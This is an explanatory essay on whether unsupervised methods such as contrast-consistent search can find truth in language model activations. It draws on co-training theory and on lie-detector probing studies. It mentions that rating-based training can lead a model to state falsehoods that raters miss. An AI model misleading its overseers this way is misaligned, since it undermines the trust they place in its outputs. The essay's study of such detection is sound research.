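# Do the classical conditions for learning without labels hold for truth in language model activations?

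## What is being searched for, and what would count as finding it?

A language model is a program that estimates which word is likely to come next in a text. Developers train it on large amounts of human writing, and then usually train it again on people's ratings of its answers. Neither kind of training rewards truth itself. Imitating human text leads a model to repeat common misconceptions, and learning from ratings can lead it to produce falsehoods that the raters miss.

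Some researchers therefore try to read whether a statement is true from a model's internal state rather than from its text. They usually start from statements that people have labeled true or false. Label-free methods don't need these labels, which matters because on the hardest questions there may be nobody who can label answers reliably. The best known is contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Burns, Ye and colleagues introduced in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022).

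Machine learning has theorems, some of them decades old, about learning with few or no labels when the data meet certain conditions. We need to decide what a label-free method should find before we can sensibly ask whether a language model's activations meet those conditions.

### Activations, probes and directions

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, usually thousands of them. The vector then passes through a series of computations called layers, each of which changes it, partly using information from earlier tokens. An activation is the vector at one layer and one token. The activation at the last token of a statement can carry information about the whole statement.

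A probe is a small classifier, separate from the model, that predicts some property from an activation. Most truth probes are linear. A linear probe multiplies each entry of the activation x by a weight, then sums the results and a constant b to get the score θ · x + b. The sigmoid function σ maps this score to a value between 0 and 1, so a score of 0 becomes 0.5 and a score of 2 becomes about 0.88. The weights θ define a direction in activation space, and the score measures how far an activation lies along it. If the activations of true statements lie further along this direction than those of false ones, across many topics and many phrasings, the direction tracks truth.

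With labels, such a direction is easy to compute by subtracting the average activation of the false statements from that of the true ones. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, did this for LLaMA-2 models, using plain statements about cities, numbers and Spanish vocabulary. In the two larger models, probes trained only on number comparisons classified the vocabulary statements with over 95% accuracy. Marks and Tegmark also pushed a model's activations along the direction or against it while the model judged whether a statement was true. They measured the effect on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means the model labels false statements true as confidently as it does true ones, or the reverse. In the 13-billion-parameter model, a difference-of-averages direction from statements about cities and their negations scored 0.85 for turning false into true and 0.97 for turning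 true into false. Logistic regression, a standard way to fit a linear probe, found a direction from the same statements that scored only 0.33 and 0.52, although the two probes were about equally accurate. A probe's accuracy alone therefore does not show whether the model uses the direction the probe found.

Linear probes have kept working on newer models. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), Bürger and colleagues distinguished clear-cut lies from truths with 94% accuracy using layer 12 of Llama-3-8B. But the idea of a single truth direction is a simplification. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that the direction depends on the layer, the difficulty of the task and whether the prompt asks the model to assess correctness. It also reports that early layers seem to hold mostly surface features of the text.

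### Four things a probe might report

The sentence "The Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon" is false, but many people believe it. A model may or may not have learned from its training text that the sentence is false, and a model told to play a tour guide who repeats legends may be about to assert it either way. A probe that scores this sentence could be detecting what is true, what the model takes to be true, what people believe, or what the model is about to say. All four agree for "Paris is in France" and for most of the sentences researchers use to build and test probes.

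Whether a statement is true depends on the world, but a probe can recover only what the model has computed about it. Burns and colleagues accept this limit on their method. The model must be able to evaluate the statement and must actually do so while processing it, and they say it is unclear when either condition holds.

What the model takes to be true is harder to determine because nobody has an answer key for it. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, give this as a reason for wanting label-free methods. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four tests for whether an internal state counts as a belief. Its readings should be accurate on matters where the model can be expected to do well. They should also be coherent, so that a statement and its negation are not both read as true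 and rephrasing a statement does not change the result. The readings should work uniformly across subjects, and the model should use the state in producing its output. A state can meet each of these standards to a greater or lesser degree, and passing one test proves little. An early supervised probe scored over 80% on a set of common facts, but its accuracy fell to between 40 and 60% when Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences.

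*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) gives a more practical, measurable definition. A model's "default belief" is the answer that its ordinary assistant persona gives consistently, over five samples, with no incentive to lie. However, the researchers discard every question on which the default answer is wrong. Default belief and truth therefore always agree in the remaining questions, so we cannot tell from their data which of the two a probe follows.

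Truth labels tend to track popular belief, because researchers can confidently label only settled claims, and most settled claims are ones that people agree on. Marks and Tegmark concede that their simple statements cannot separate truth from "commonly believed" or "verifiable". *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) similarly concludes that its probes probably capture an overlap between widely accepted beliefs and objective facts.

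The remaining possibility is that a probe tracks what the model is about to say. After the words "The city of Paris is not in", the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model rates "France" as the most likely country to follow, although the finished sentence would be false. Across the negated city statements, Marks and Tegmark found a correlation of −0.63 between a statement's truth and the probability the model gave it, so a probe for likely text and a probe for truth would give different results here. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) describes probes built to predict, from the last token before the answer, whether the model will write "True" or "False" as instructed.

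Researchers have tried hardest in role-play studies to separate a model's own view from its output, and their results are mixed. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play historical figures and then scored falsehoods that the figure would have accepted, such as the claim that light travels through an aether. Fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on in-character answers thoroughly changed what it said, but moved the score for these falsehoods by only 0.05 on a scale from 0 (the average false statement) to 1 (the average true one). Falsehoods the figure would have rejected scored lower, so the persona did have some effect. By contrast, *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that factuality readings reversed for questions connected with a role-play, while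 readings for unrelated questions held roughly steady. In *Not One Belief* (2026), a probe was fitted on a model's first answer and then frozen, and over the following turns its reading moved with whichever answer the model kept.

Part of the disagreement may come from differences in set-up. Sturgeon and colleagues scored isolated statements in the user's turn, whereas the other two studies asked about matters the dialogue had raised. The choice of probe also matters a lot. Von Klinski and colleagues ran eight earlier probes through three tests, each of which separates truth from something else a probe might track. In one test, the model plays a character, Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 = 13 and may or may not say so. A probe that scores 13 as true is tracking what Nora believes or says, rather than what is true. Each probe failed at least one test.

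### Contrast-consistent search, step by step

A clear-cut yes-or-no question has exactly one correct answer, so the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" should add up to one. Burns and colleagues' method, CCS, uses this constraint as a training signal that needs no labels.

The researchers write each question out twice, once with each answer, to make a contrast pair such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The model reads both texts, and the researchers record the activation at the last token of each. The two activations differ for two obvious reasons: one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and one is true and the other false. Only the second difference is of interest, so the researchers remove the first by subtracting the average "Yes" activation from each "Yes" activation, and likewise for "No". Without this step, the activations would form two clumps, one for each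 answer word, and a probe could learn to tell the clumps apart instead of telling true from false.

A linear probe with a sigmoid then turns each centred activation into a probability that the text is true. Call the two results p(Yes) and p(No). Training adjusts the weights so as to make the sum of two penalties small:

consistency loss = [p(Yes) − (1 − p(No))]²

confidence loss = min{p(Yes), p(No)}²

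Suppose the probe gives p(Yes) = 0.9 and p(No) = 0.2. The consistency loss is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01, because the two numbers add up to 1.1 instead of 1. The confidence loss is 0.2² = 0.04, because the smaller number is not 0. The total is 0.05. Each loss penalizes a constant answer that would reduce the other to zero. A probe that always answers 0.5 has a consistency loss of 0 but a confidence loss of 0.25, and one that always answers 0 has a confidence loss of 0 but a consistency loss of 1.

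CCS gets its final answer by averaging two estimates of the same quantity, p(Yes) and 1 − p(No). Here the average is (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85, which is above 0.5, so the answer is "Yes". If the probe had given 0.2 for "Yes" and 0.9 for "No", the loss would still have been 0.05, but the average would have been 0.15 and the answer "No". The loss therefore doesn't determine which side is true. Burns and colleagues used whichever labelling scored better in their evaluation.

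Their 2022 results cover six models from 2019 to 2021 and ten datasets, ranging from film reviews to common-sense reasoning. CCS answered 71.2% of the questions correctly on average. Asking the models directly, with a correction for any lean towards one answer ("calibrated zero-shot"), gave 67.2%. A logistic regression probe trained on the labels reached 83.7%, which the researchers treat as a ceiling. These averages exclude one of the six models, T0, whose developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. CCS also varied less with the wording of the prompt than calibrated zero-shot did, with a standard deviation of 3.2 points against 6.1.

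The gain varied by model. It was large for T5 (71.5% against 58.8%) and negative for RoBERTa (62.1% against 64.3%). A probe trained only on Amazon product reviews still averaged 71.8% on the other tasks, which is decent evidence that CCS had found more than a quirk of one dataset. The researchers also tried to mislead the models by putting absurd answers before the question. For one model, UnifiedQA, direct accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This is consistent with the probe reading knowledge that the output contradicts, but the prefix may only have confused the model, since correct answers in the same position had much the same effect.

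Another method uses no consistency loss. It takes the difference between the two activations in each pair and finds the direction along which these differences vary most. This method scored 70.1%, so most of the success seems to come from the contrast pairs and rather little from the logic of the loss.

Newer comparisons have been less favorable to CCS. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports that CCS scored 67.0% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 63.0% on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. These scores are for the best layer and the better of the two labellings. The paper's own label-free method, which searches for answers that fit together according to the model, scored 77.0% on GSM8K and 90.9% on TruthfulQA.

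### A good score and a guarantee

A score of 71.2% means that the probe's answers matched the labels on 71.2% of the labeled questions. Label-free methods are meant to answer questions without labels, and the score is only weak evidence of how well the probe would do on those. If the probe had picked up what educated people believe, it might have scored the same, and it would be wrong wherever educated people are wrong.

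The benchmarks may also have been too easy. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, note that test sets often have equal numbers of true and false items, include only questions that the model can answer, and contain no feature more salient to the model than truth. They built datasets without these simplifications, and no technique they tried did reliably well on any of the three problems.

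A guarantee is a proof that, whenever the data meet stated conditions, any rule that fits the data well must agree with the intended one, apart from a small error. The key notion is identifiability, which means that no other answer fits the available data as well as the correct one. The equation x + y = 10 does not identify x, whereas x² = 9 narrows it to 3 or −3, and knowing that x is positive would determine which. Truth could likewise be identifiable except for a swap of "true" and "false" throughout.

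CCS has no such guarantee. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) observes that the requirement that two probabilities add up to one applies to any yes-or-no property, and Farquhar and colleagues prove that arbitrary features can satisfy the CCS loss just as well as truth does. The feature that training finds may well be truth, but this depends on factors such as the prompt, the optimiser and the model.

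Ruling out the rivals requires further assumptions, and classical machine learning offers four. Independent views means that each example comes with two or more separate sources of information about its class, and that once the true label is known, one source gives no further information about another. Low-density separation means that the boundary between the classes runs through a region with few data points. Invariance means that certain known changes to the input, such as paraphrasing, preserve an example's class but change the features one wants to exclude. Anchors are a few examples whose class is known in advance, or a constraint that serves the same purpose, and they settle which side of the boundary is which class.

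## Why is logical consistency not enough to single out truth?

Burns and colleagues base CCS on the assumption that truth has consistency properties that few other features in a language model are likely to share. The CCS loss checks only one such property, the consistency of "Yes" with "No". Farquhar and colleagues proved two theorems showing that this check excludes very little. The proofs require only the two loss formulas and school algebra.

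### Any yes-or-no feature reaches zero loss

By the first theorem, for any rule h that assigns each question a 1 or a 0, some probe has the lowest possible CCS loss and matches h on every question. The rule could be "the correct answer is Yes", "the question mentions an animal" or the result of a coin toss for each question.

To build this probe, set p(Yes) = h and p(No) = 1 − h for every question, and put these values into the formulas:

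consistency loss = [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = [h − h]² = 0

confidence loss = min{h, 1 − h}² = 0

The second line holds because h is either 0 or 1, so one of the two numbers in the brackets is always 0. The final answer is the average of p(Yes) and 1 − p(No), both of which equal h. Neither loss can fall below zero, so a probe for truth can at best match this one's losses.

Four questions are enough to see the problem:

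| Question | Correct answer | Truth probe: p(Yes), p(No) | Mentions an animal? | Animal probe: p(Yes), p(No) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | Yes | 1, 0 | Yes | 1, 0 |
| Is Paris in Spain? | No | 0, 1 | No | 0, 1 |
| Do spiders have six legs? | No | 0, 1 | Yes | 1, 0 |
| Is 7 greater than 5? | Yes | 1, 0 | No | 0, 1 |

For both probes, the two probabilities in every row add up to 1 and one of them is 0, so both probes have zero loss. Yet they give opposite answers to the last two questions. There are 16 ways to answer four yes-or-no questions, and each has its own zero-loss probe. A fifth question raises the number to 32, so adding unlabeled questions does not help the loss pick out truth.

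To reach zero loss, the animal probe has to output 1 when exactly one of two conditions holds (an exclusive or): the text mentions an animal, or it ends in "No". A probe that only detected animals would have a high consistency loss, because both versions of the spider question mention spiders and would get the same probability. Truth has the same exclusive-or structure, since a text is true when either the correct answer is "Yes" or the text ends in "No", but not both.

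### Other answers at the same loss

The probe in this proof outputs exact zeros and ones, which a sigmoid can only approach. The second theorem covers probes with any outputs. For any probe and any list g of answers, there is another probe with the same loss whose answers are g.

For each question, the construction keeps both probabilities if the original probe's answer matches the one in g. Otherwise, it replaces p(Yes) with 1 − p(Yes) and p(No) with 1 − p(No). The consistency loss is the square of p(Yes) + p(No) − 1. The replacement only changes the sign of this quantity, so the loss stays the same. The averaged prediction changes from m to 1 − m, which flips the answer unless m is exactly 0.5.

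The confidence loss needs a small correction before the proof goes through. In its original form it rewards probabilities near 0 but not probabilities near 1, and as a result the best constant output is 0.4 instead of something symmetric around 0.5. Farquhar and colleagues remove this bias with a symmetrised version:

confidence loss = min{p(Yes), p(No), 1 − p(Yes), 1 − p(No)}²

Replacing both probabilities by their complements only reorders the four numbers, so the smallest stays the same.

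In the earlier example, p(Yes) = 0.9 and p(No) = 0.2. Replacing these with their complements, 0.1 and 0.8, leaves both the consistency loss and the symmetrised confidence loss at 0.01, but moves the averaged prediction from 0.85 to 0.15. The original loss has the same problem, because exchanging p(Yes) and p(No) flips the answer without changing that loss. One can flip the answers to any selection of questions in this way.

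Both theorems concern one particular loss, and stricter consistency tests would exclude some of the rivals to truth. For example, the animal rule answers "Yes" to "Are cats mammals, and is Paris in Spain?" because the question mentions an animal, but it answers "No" to "Is Paris in Spain?" alone. A test on conjunctions would exclude this rule. It would not exclude the opinions of someone whose beliefs are coherent but mistaken. Farquhar and colleagues expect language models to represent many such sets of beliefs, because doing so helps to predict what people write.

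### Can a linear probe get there?

These rival probes may not arise in practice. CCS normally trains a linear probe, which may be too simple to express them, and training might never find one even if it is available. Farquhar and colleagues concede both points in the paper. In an online discussion of it, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues add that the burden of proof should fall on those who expect linear probes to find knowledge, since nobody has shown that they should do so without also finding many other things.

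Part of the reply fails because a linear probe with enough weights can fit any labelling. The probe has one weight for each dimension of the activation space, and each activation adds one equation, requiring the weighted sum of its coordinates to equal a chosen score. If there are at least as many dimensions as activations, and no activation is a weighted sum of the others, the equations have a solution for any choice of scores. With large enough positive and negative scores, the probe can fit any labelling with a loss arbitrarily close to zero.

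Mean subtraction removes a little of this freedom. It makes the "Yes" activations sum to zero, and the "No" activations too, so both sets of texts have the constant b as their average score, whatever the weights are. The probe answers "Yes" to a question exactly when the "Yes" text scores higher than the "No" text. Since the averages are equal, neither text can score higher on every question, so the probe cannot give every question the same answer.

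Mean subtraction rules out no other labellings. In the example, the animal probe can give the four "Yes" texts scores of 5, −5, 5 and −5 and the "No" texts the reverse, because each set averages zero. The sigmoid turns a score of 5 into 0.993. A probe can produce 14 of the 16 labellings, provided that mean subtraction is the only source of dependence among the activations, which requires at least six dimensions.

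Lopsided labellings are possible but need extreme scores. If a probe answers "Yes" to 99 questions out of 100, the gap between the two scores on the remaining question has to be 99 times the average gap on the others. The true labelling is also lopsided when most of the correct answers are "Yes". Burns and colleagues balanced their datasets, and *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* reports that CCS can perform worse on unbalanced data. Balancing a dataset requires knowing its labels, so balancing introduced some supervision before training.

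Whether the count applies to the original experiments depends on the number of activations and their dimension. Roger (2023) reports in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* that UnifiedQA's activations have 1,024 dimensions and GPT-J's have 4,096. For most datasets Burns and colleagues trained on 600 questions, which gives 1,200 activations for each prompt wording. That is fewer than GPT-J's dimensions, so a linear probe trained on one wording could fit almost any labelling. The main results pool about nine wordings, or roughly 10,800 activations, so the proof no longer applies, though this does not mean that truth is the only labelling a probe could fit. Burns and colleagues also trained on much smaller samples and found that CCS often did well with very few pairs. In those runs the loss ruled out almost no labellings, so something else must have led the probe towards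 truth.

A probe that fit arbitrary labels would do no better than chance on new questions, but CCS probes carry over to other datasets. A serious rival to truth must therefore also be something the model computes for new questions. Exclusive-or combinations may qualify. A commenter on Farquhar and colleagues' discussion explains that subtracting the mean removes the direction for the answer word but leaves any separate direction for the exclusive-or of the answer word and another feature. The commenter claims that models do have such directions, perhaps because they make many later computations easier. Farquhar and colleagues' experiments fit this account, since CCS often learned which of two irrelevant words they had added to each prompt.

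### What training finds

Roger examined how many good probes there are in UnifiedQA and GPT-J, using only datasets on which a probe trained with labels reached at least 90% accuracy. He trained a probe with CCS, then another with a direction at right angles to the first, and continued until he had twenty. On all datasets combined, accuracy declined only slightly over the twenty rounds. In UnifiedQA, removing the first direction lowered accuracy from 92% to 91%.

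Twenty orthogonal probes need not represent twenty different notions of truth. Roger gives a toy case in which every positive example has the activation (1, 1, …, 1) and every negative one (−1, −1, …, −1). Each entry alone then classifies perfectly, so probes that each read a different entry are orthogonal but give the same answers. One of the CCS researchers made a similar point in reply, arguing that many different boundaries can separate two clusters that are far apart in a high-dimensional space. The probes could not differ much on the labeled questions, since a probe with 92% accuracy and one with 91% must agree on at least 83% of them. These accuracies don't measure whether the probes would also agree on questions that nobody can label, which is what matters for CCS.

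Roger tried to determine how many truth features there are by removing the direction that runs from the average false activation to the average true one. Afterwards, both CCS and the supervised probe fell to about 50%. This is only weak evidence for a single feature, because a commenter got the same result with artificial data that contained two separate informative dimensions.

Roger also measured untrained probes with random weights, which averaged 75% accuracy on some easy datasets. A small part of this comes from scoring each probe by the better of its two labellings. For 400 independent coin tosses, the better labelling would be right about 52% of the time. A random direction can reach 75% only if the difference between true and false texts is large compared with other variation in the activations. CCS still did clearly better than random probes. The CCS researcher pointed out that going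 from 75% to 95% cuts the errors to a fifth, and doubted that random probes would do so well on most models and datasets.

On test questions, the trained probes often rated both members of a pair as true, or both as false. Their CCS loss was sometimes higher than 0.2, the loss of a probe that outputs 0.4 for every text. An inconsistent probe can still answer correctly. If it gives 0.99 to "Yes" and 0.7 to "No", its loss is very high, about 0.97, but its averaged prediction is 0.645, so it answers "Yes". High accuracy on new questions therefore does not show that the probe has found something that behaves like a probability of truth.

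Even so, ten training runs from different random starting points produced roughly similar directions, at least on datasets where CCS was accurate. The loss has many equally good solutions, so it does not explain this similarity.

### Why CCS works as well as it does

*LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* gives the most direct evidence on what steers the training, by training probes on Llama-2-7b with the full loss, the confidence loss alone and the consistency loss alone. On five datasets where CCS does well, probes trained with the full loss average 95.6%, compared with 93.8% for the confidence loss alone and 65.4% for the consistency loss alone. So the consistency loss, which expresses the logic of negation, contributes little here.

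The confidence loss was meant only to stop the probe from answering 0.5 to everything. The paper tests this by blocking that solution in other ways. It fixes the length of the weight vector, so that the weights cannot all shrink to zero, and removes directions in which the training activations don't vary. The consistency loss alone still performs poorly. The confidence loss also favours directions along which the activations vary a lot, because these produce large scores for a given size of weights. On film reviews, probes trained with only the confidence loss lay close to the direction of greatest variance, with an average cosine similarity above 0.5 (1 would mean the same direction).

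This fits the earlier finding that one can drop the loss and use principal component analysis (PCA) to find the direction along which the differences within pairs vary most. Farquhar and colleagues note that Emmons (2023) pointed out that this reaches about 97–98% of CCS's accuracy. Looking for a direction along which the differences form two clusters did equally well, at 70.2% accuracy. On the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, Farquhar and colleagues found that k-means clustering roughly matched CCS and varied less between runs.

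They also compared the answers of CCS and PCA question by question. Two unrelated methods that are each 80% accurate would agree on 68% of questions (64% where both are right and 4% where both are wrong). In every case they examined, CCS and PCA agreed more often than this kind of calculation predicts, and they conclude that the consistency condition has little effect. But this evidence is weaker than it looks, because any two methods that read the same knowledge will fail on the questions the model gets wrong, which alone raises their agreement above the level for unrelated methods.

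PCA is also less different from CCS than it seems. Call the scores of the two texts in a pair s(Yes) and s(No). The variance that PCA maximises splits into three parts:

Var[s(Yes) − s(No)] = Var[s(Yes)] + Var[s(No)] − 2 Cov[s(Yes), s(No)]

The first two terms are large when scores lie far from their average, which resembles confidence. The covariance measures whether the two scores rise and fall together, so subtracting it favors directions where one score rises as the other falls, which resembles consistency. PCA therefore favors opposite scores, even though its objective doesn't refer to probabilities or negation.

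PCA is sometimes not enough. When the probes in *Contrastive Eigenproblems* use the activation at the full stop after the answer, PCA scores between 51% and 56% on number comparisons, city locations and Amazon reviews, while CCS typically scores between 92% and 98%. Something else varies more than truth at that position, so truth appears only in the second or fourth strongest direction. The paper's own method looks for directions in which a pair's two activations cancel out unusually well given how much they vary, and it matches CCS on all three datasets. Consistency does help here, because it excludes features that vary a lot but don't reverse within a pair.

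Logical consistency cannot choose between features that all reverse when the answer changes, so the result depends on how the pairs are built. Writing a question twice with only the answer changed keeps the topic and almost all of the wording fixed, so truth is one of the few things left to differ. The researcher supplies this information by building the pairs, and it can be incomplete. In COPA, a dataset about causes and effects, the two candidate answers often differ in how pleasant they are as well as in correctness. The strongest direction in Llama-2-7b follows this difference in sentiment and picks the correct answer only 53% of the time, while the second strongest reaches 70%. The researchers needed labels to find out that the second was better. To prove that a label-free method will find truth in such a case, we need a condition that truth meets and sentiment does not.

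## Do language models offer independent views of truth?

A second source of information about each statement can supply such a condition. If two sources have nothing in common except the truth of a statement, only truth can make them agree more often than chance. Blum and Mitchell (1998) proved a theorem based on this idea in *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*. They wanted to identify course home pages among university web pages. Each page had two views, the words on the page and the words in links to it from other pages.

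### How one view can teach another

The theorem has two main conditions. Each view must be sufficient, which means that some rule classifies every example correctly from that view alone. The views must also be conditionally independent given the label:

P(x₁ | x₂, label) = P(x₁ | label)

Here x₁ and x₂ are the two views of one example. Among course home pages, the words on a page would then not help predict the words in the links to it.

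Under these conditions, unlabeled examples are enough to learn an accurate classifier, given an algorithm that can learn from examples with randomly wrong labels and a weak predictor on the first view. The weak predictor is itself a small amount of supervision. It could be the presence of the word "handouts", because a page that contains it is somewhat more likely to belong to a course.

The proof uses the weak predictor's guesses from the first view as labels for the second. Let p be the share of examples that are positive, c the share that the predictor marks as positive, and q the share of those marks that are correct. The guesses then mislabel the following fractions of the two classes:

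positives mislabeled: α = 1 − qc/p

negatives mislabeled: β = (1 − q)c/(1 − p)

Suppose half of all pages are course pages, "handouts" appears on 20% of pages, and 70% of the pages with that word are course pages. Then the guesses mark 28% of course pages as positive and only 12% of the others, so α is 0.72 and β is 0.12.

Independence means that within each class, the link words do not predict which labels are wrong, so a learner that sees only those words cannot learn the errors. With enough pages, the learner can use the difference between 28% and 12% to find which link words go with course pages. Blum and Mitchell prove that this works whenever α + β is below 1, which holds for any predictor that meets their definition of weakly useful.

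Learning goes wrong if the errors follow a pattern. If the first view marks popular myths as true, and myths are easy to recognize in the second view, the second learner will learn that myths are true. More unlabeled data will make it learn this more reliably.

Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues (2016), in *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise*, use a limit similar to the one on α + β. They point out that without it, swapping the two labels gives another solution that fits the noisy labels equally well. They also extend the co-training result to overlapping classes, where no rule classifies every example correctly.

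In Blum and Mitchell's experiment, the two classifiers took turns labeling the pages they were most confident about. With 12 labeled pages to start from, this reduced the combined classifier's error from 11.1% to 5.0%. Always answering "not a course page" would give an error of 22%. The classifier for link words improved only from 12.4% to 11.6%, perhaps because links contain so few words. The experiment covered one dataset and one category, and it didn't test whether the views were independent.

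### Views with weaker links

Blum and Mitchell doubt that independence is realistic, and use a graph to explain why. The graph has a point for every possible x₁ and every possible x₂, and two points are connected if some example combines them. Both views must give the same label, so everything in one connected piece of the graph belongs to one class. Under independence, every positive x₁ can occur with every positive x₂, and likewise for negatives, so the graph has only two pieces. Only four labelings then make the views agree everywhere: the true one, the true one with the classes swapped, all positive, and all negative. It would be surprising if unlabeled web pages narrowed the possible labelings to four.

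Balcan, Blum and Yang (2004), in *Co-Training and Expansion*, replace independence with a much weaker condition. Suppose each view has a classifier that is confident about some of the positive examples and has no opinion on the rest. The positive examples are ε-expanding if, whichever examples the two classifiers are confident about,

P(exactly one is confident) ≥ ε · min{P(both are confident), P(neither is confident)}

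The left side covers the examples that one classifier can teach the other. If both classifiers are confident about 10% of the positives, exactly one about 5%, and neither about 85%, the inequality holds for any ε up to 0.5. If both were always confident about the same examples, the left side would be zero and neither could help the other. Wang and Zhou (2017) note in *Theoretical Foundation of Co-Training and Disagreement-Based Algorithms* that without disagreement, co-training becomes self-training, in which a classifier learns from its own guesses.

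Balcan and colleagues give an example in which the data form clusters in each view. Independence would require each positive cluster in the first view to occur with every positive cluster in the second. Expansion can hold even if each occurs with only three of them. If these pairings connect the clusters well and the learner gives everything in a cluster the same label, a label spreads from one cluster to three, from those to their neighbors, and eventually to the whole class.

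Because its condition is weaker, the proof needs better classifiers, which must never be confident and wrong. A probe on a language model could easily break this requirement, since it may be confident and wrong about a widespread myth. Balcan and colleagues also work out roughly what happens if the two views sometimes belong to different classes. At first the classifiers cover more of the positives while the share of errors grows slowly. Once they cover most of the positives, the errors keep spreading and the share of correct labels falls fast.

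### Accuracy from agreement rates

Independence also lets us estimate how accurate the views are without any labels. Take two views with error rates e₁ and e₂, both below one half in each class and independent given the truth. The views disagree when exactly one of them is wrong:

P(disagree) = e₁(1 − e₂) + e₂(1 − e₁) = e₁ + e₂(1 − 2e₁)

The last term cannot be negative, so e₁ is at most the disagreement rate, and the same goes for e₂. Two such views that disagree on 5% of statements are each wrong on at most 5%. Dasgupta, Littman and McAllester (2001), in *PAC Generalization Bounds for Co-training*, prove an error bound for co-training that justifies training classifiers to agree. The consistency loss in CCS likewise pushes two estimates of the same answer to agree. But the bound depends on independence, because two views that make the same mistakes never disagree, however many mistakes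 they make.

With three views, agreement rates determine the accuracies exactly, apart from the label swap. The idea goes back to *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979), which estimated the error rates of observers who contributed to a patient's record, even though the true answers were unknown. *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure* (Steinhardt and Liang, 2016) extends it to graded scores, such as predicted probabilities, without assuming a particular distribution for the scores.

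The simplest case needs only multiplication. In this example, y is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and half the statements are true. Three views, v₁, v₂ and v₃, each give +1 or −1, with accuracies of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 on both true and false statements. The product v₁y is +1 when the first view is right and −1 when it is wrong, so its average is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The averages for the other two views are 0.4 and 0.2.

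We cannot observe these averages without labels, but we can observe how often the views agree. Since the views are independent given the truth, the average product of two views is the product of their separate averages:

average of v₁v₂ = 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24

average of v₁v₃ = 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12

average of v₂v₃ = 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08

These correspond to agreement on 62%, 56% and 54% of statements. To go backwards, multiply the first two and divide by the third:

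(0.24 × 0.12) / 0.08 = 0.36 = 0.6²

The first view's average is therefore 0.6 or −0.6. If it is 0.6, the other two averages are 0.24/0.6 = 0.4 and 0.12/0.6 = 0.2, and the accuracies are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 again. If it is −0.6, the accuracies are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, which is the same solution with "true" and "false" exchanged.

Two views would not be enough, because they give only one average product, and its value of 0.24 could come from accuracies of 0.8 and 0.7 or from 0.9 and 0.65. The views must also carry some information about the label. Steinhardt and Liang show that the number of examples the method requires grows without limit as the views become uninformative.

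Now suppose the three views depend on truth only through a shared belief, which is correct for 75% of true statements and 75% of false ones. Each view matches this belief with the same accuracy as before (0.8, 0.7 or 0.6), and its errors are random. Replacing "truth" with "belief" in the calculation changes none of the numbers, so the observable data are identical. The first view is right about the truth if the belief is right and the view matches it (0.75 × 0.8 = 0.60), or if the belief is wrong and the view differs from it (0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05), so its accuracy on truth is 0.65.

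| | Views that report truth | Views that report a shared belief |
|---|---|---|
| Observed average products | 0.24, 0.12, 0.08 | 0.24, 0.12, 0.08 |
| Accuracies the method recovers | 0.80, 0.70, 0.60 | 0.80, 0.70, 0.60 |
| Actual accuracies against truth | 0.80, 0.70, 0.60 | 0.65, 0.60, 0.55 |

In the second case the views are not independent given the truth. If they were, the average of v₁v₂ would be 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 instead of 0.24. But a researcher needs labels to find the 0.3 and the 0.2, so they can't detect this dependence without labels.

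A fourth view makes it possible to test for independence, but the test doesn't detect this problem. If four views are independent, the average product of views 1 and 2 times that of views 3 and 4 must equal the average product of views 1 and 3 times that of views 2 and 4. This equality would fail if two views shared an error that the others didn't. It holds for four views of a common belief, because they are independent given that belief.

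Steinhardt and Liang's method still works if the views are independent only within subclasses, such as different ways of writing the digit 4. We might treat "true and believed", "true and disbelieved", "false and believed" and "false and disbelieved" as four subclasses. However, each view must respond differently to each subclass, and a view that depends only on belief responds the same way to "true and believed" and "false and believed". We would also need to know which of the recovered subclasses contain the true statements.

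### Layers, tokens and versions of a question

Activations at different layers or tokens could serve as different views. The simplest choice would be to probe an early, a middle and a late layer, but these views may not be independent because the model computes each layer from the one before it. If one layer's activations completely determine a later layer's, the two can be independent given the truth only if the later activations are the same for all true statements and the same for all false ones. No layer meets this condition, since its activations also carry the topic and the wording.

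Steinhardt and Liang's theorem is less demanding because it needs only the scores to be independent, not everything in the views. Two probes might make separate errors if each misreads its layer differently. But they will share an error when the model has learned a fact wrongly, because the wrong answer passes from layer to layer. Using much earlier layers doesn't solve this, as those seem to hold mostly surface features and so are not sufficient.

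Shared errors also make the three-view method overestimate the accuracy of the views that share them. Suppose that probes on two layers always give the same answer and are right 70% of the time, while a third, independent view is right 60% of the time. The average products are 1, 0.08 and 0.08, and the formula gives (1 × 0.08)/0.08 = 1. The estimated accuracy is therefore 100% for the two probes and 54% for the third view.

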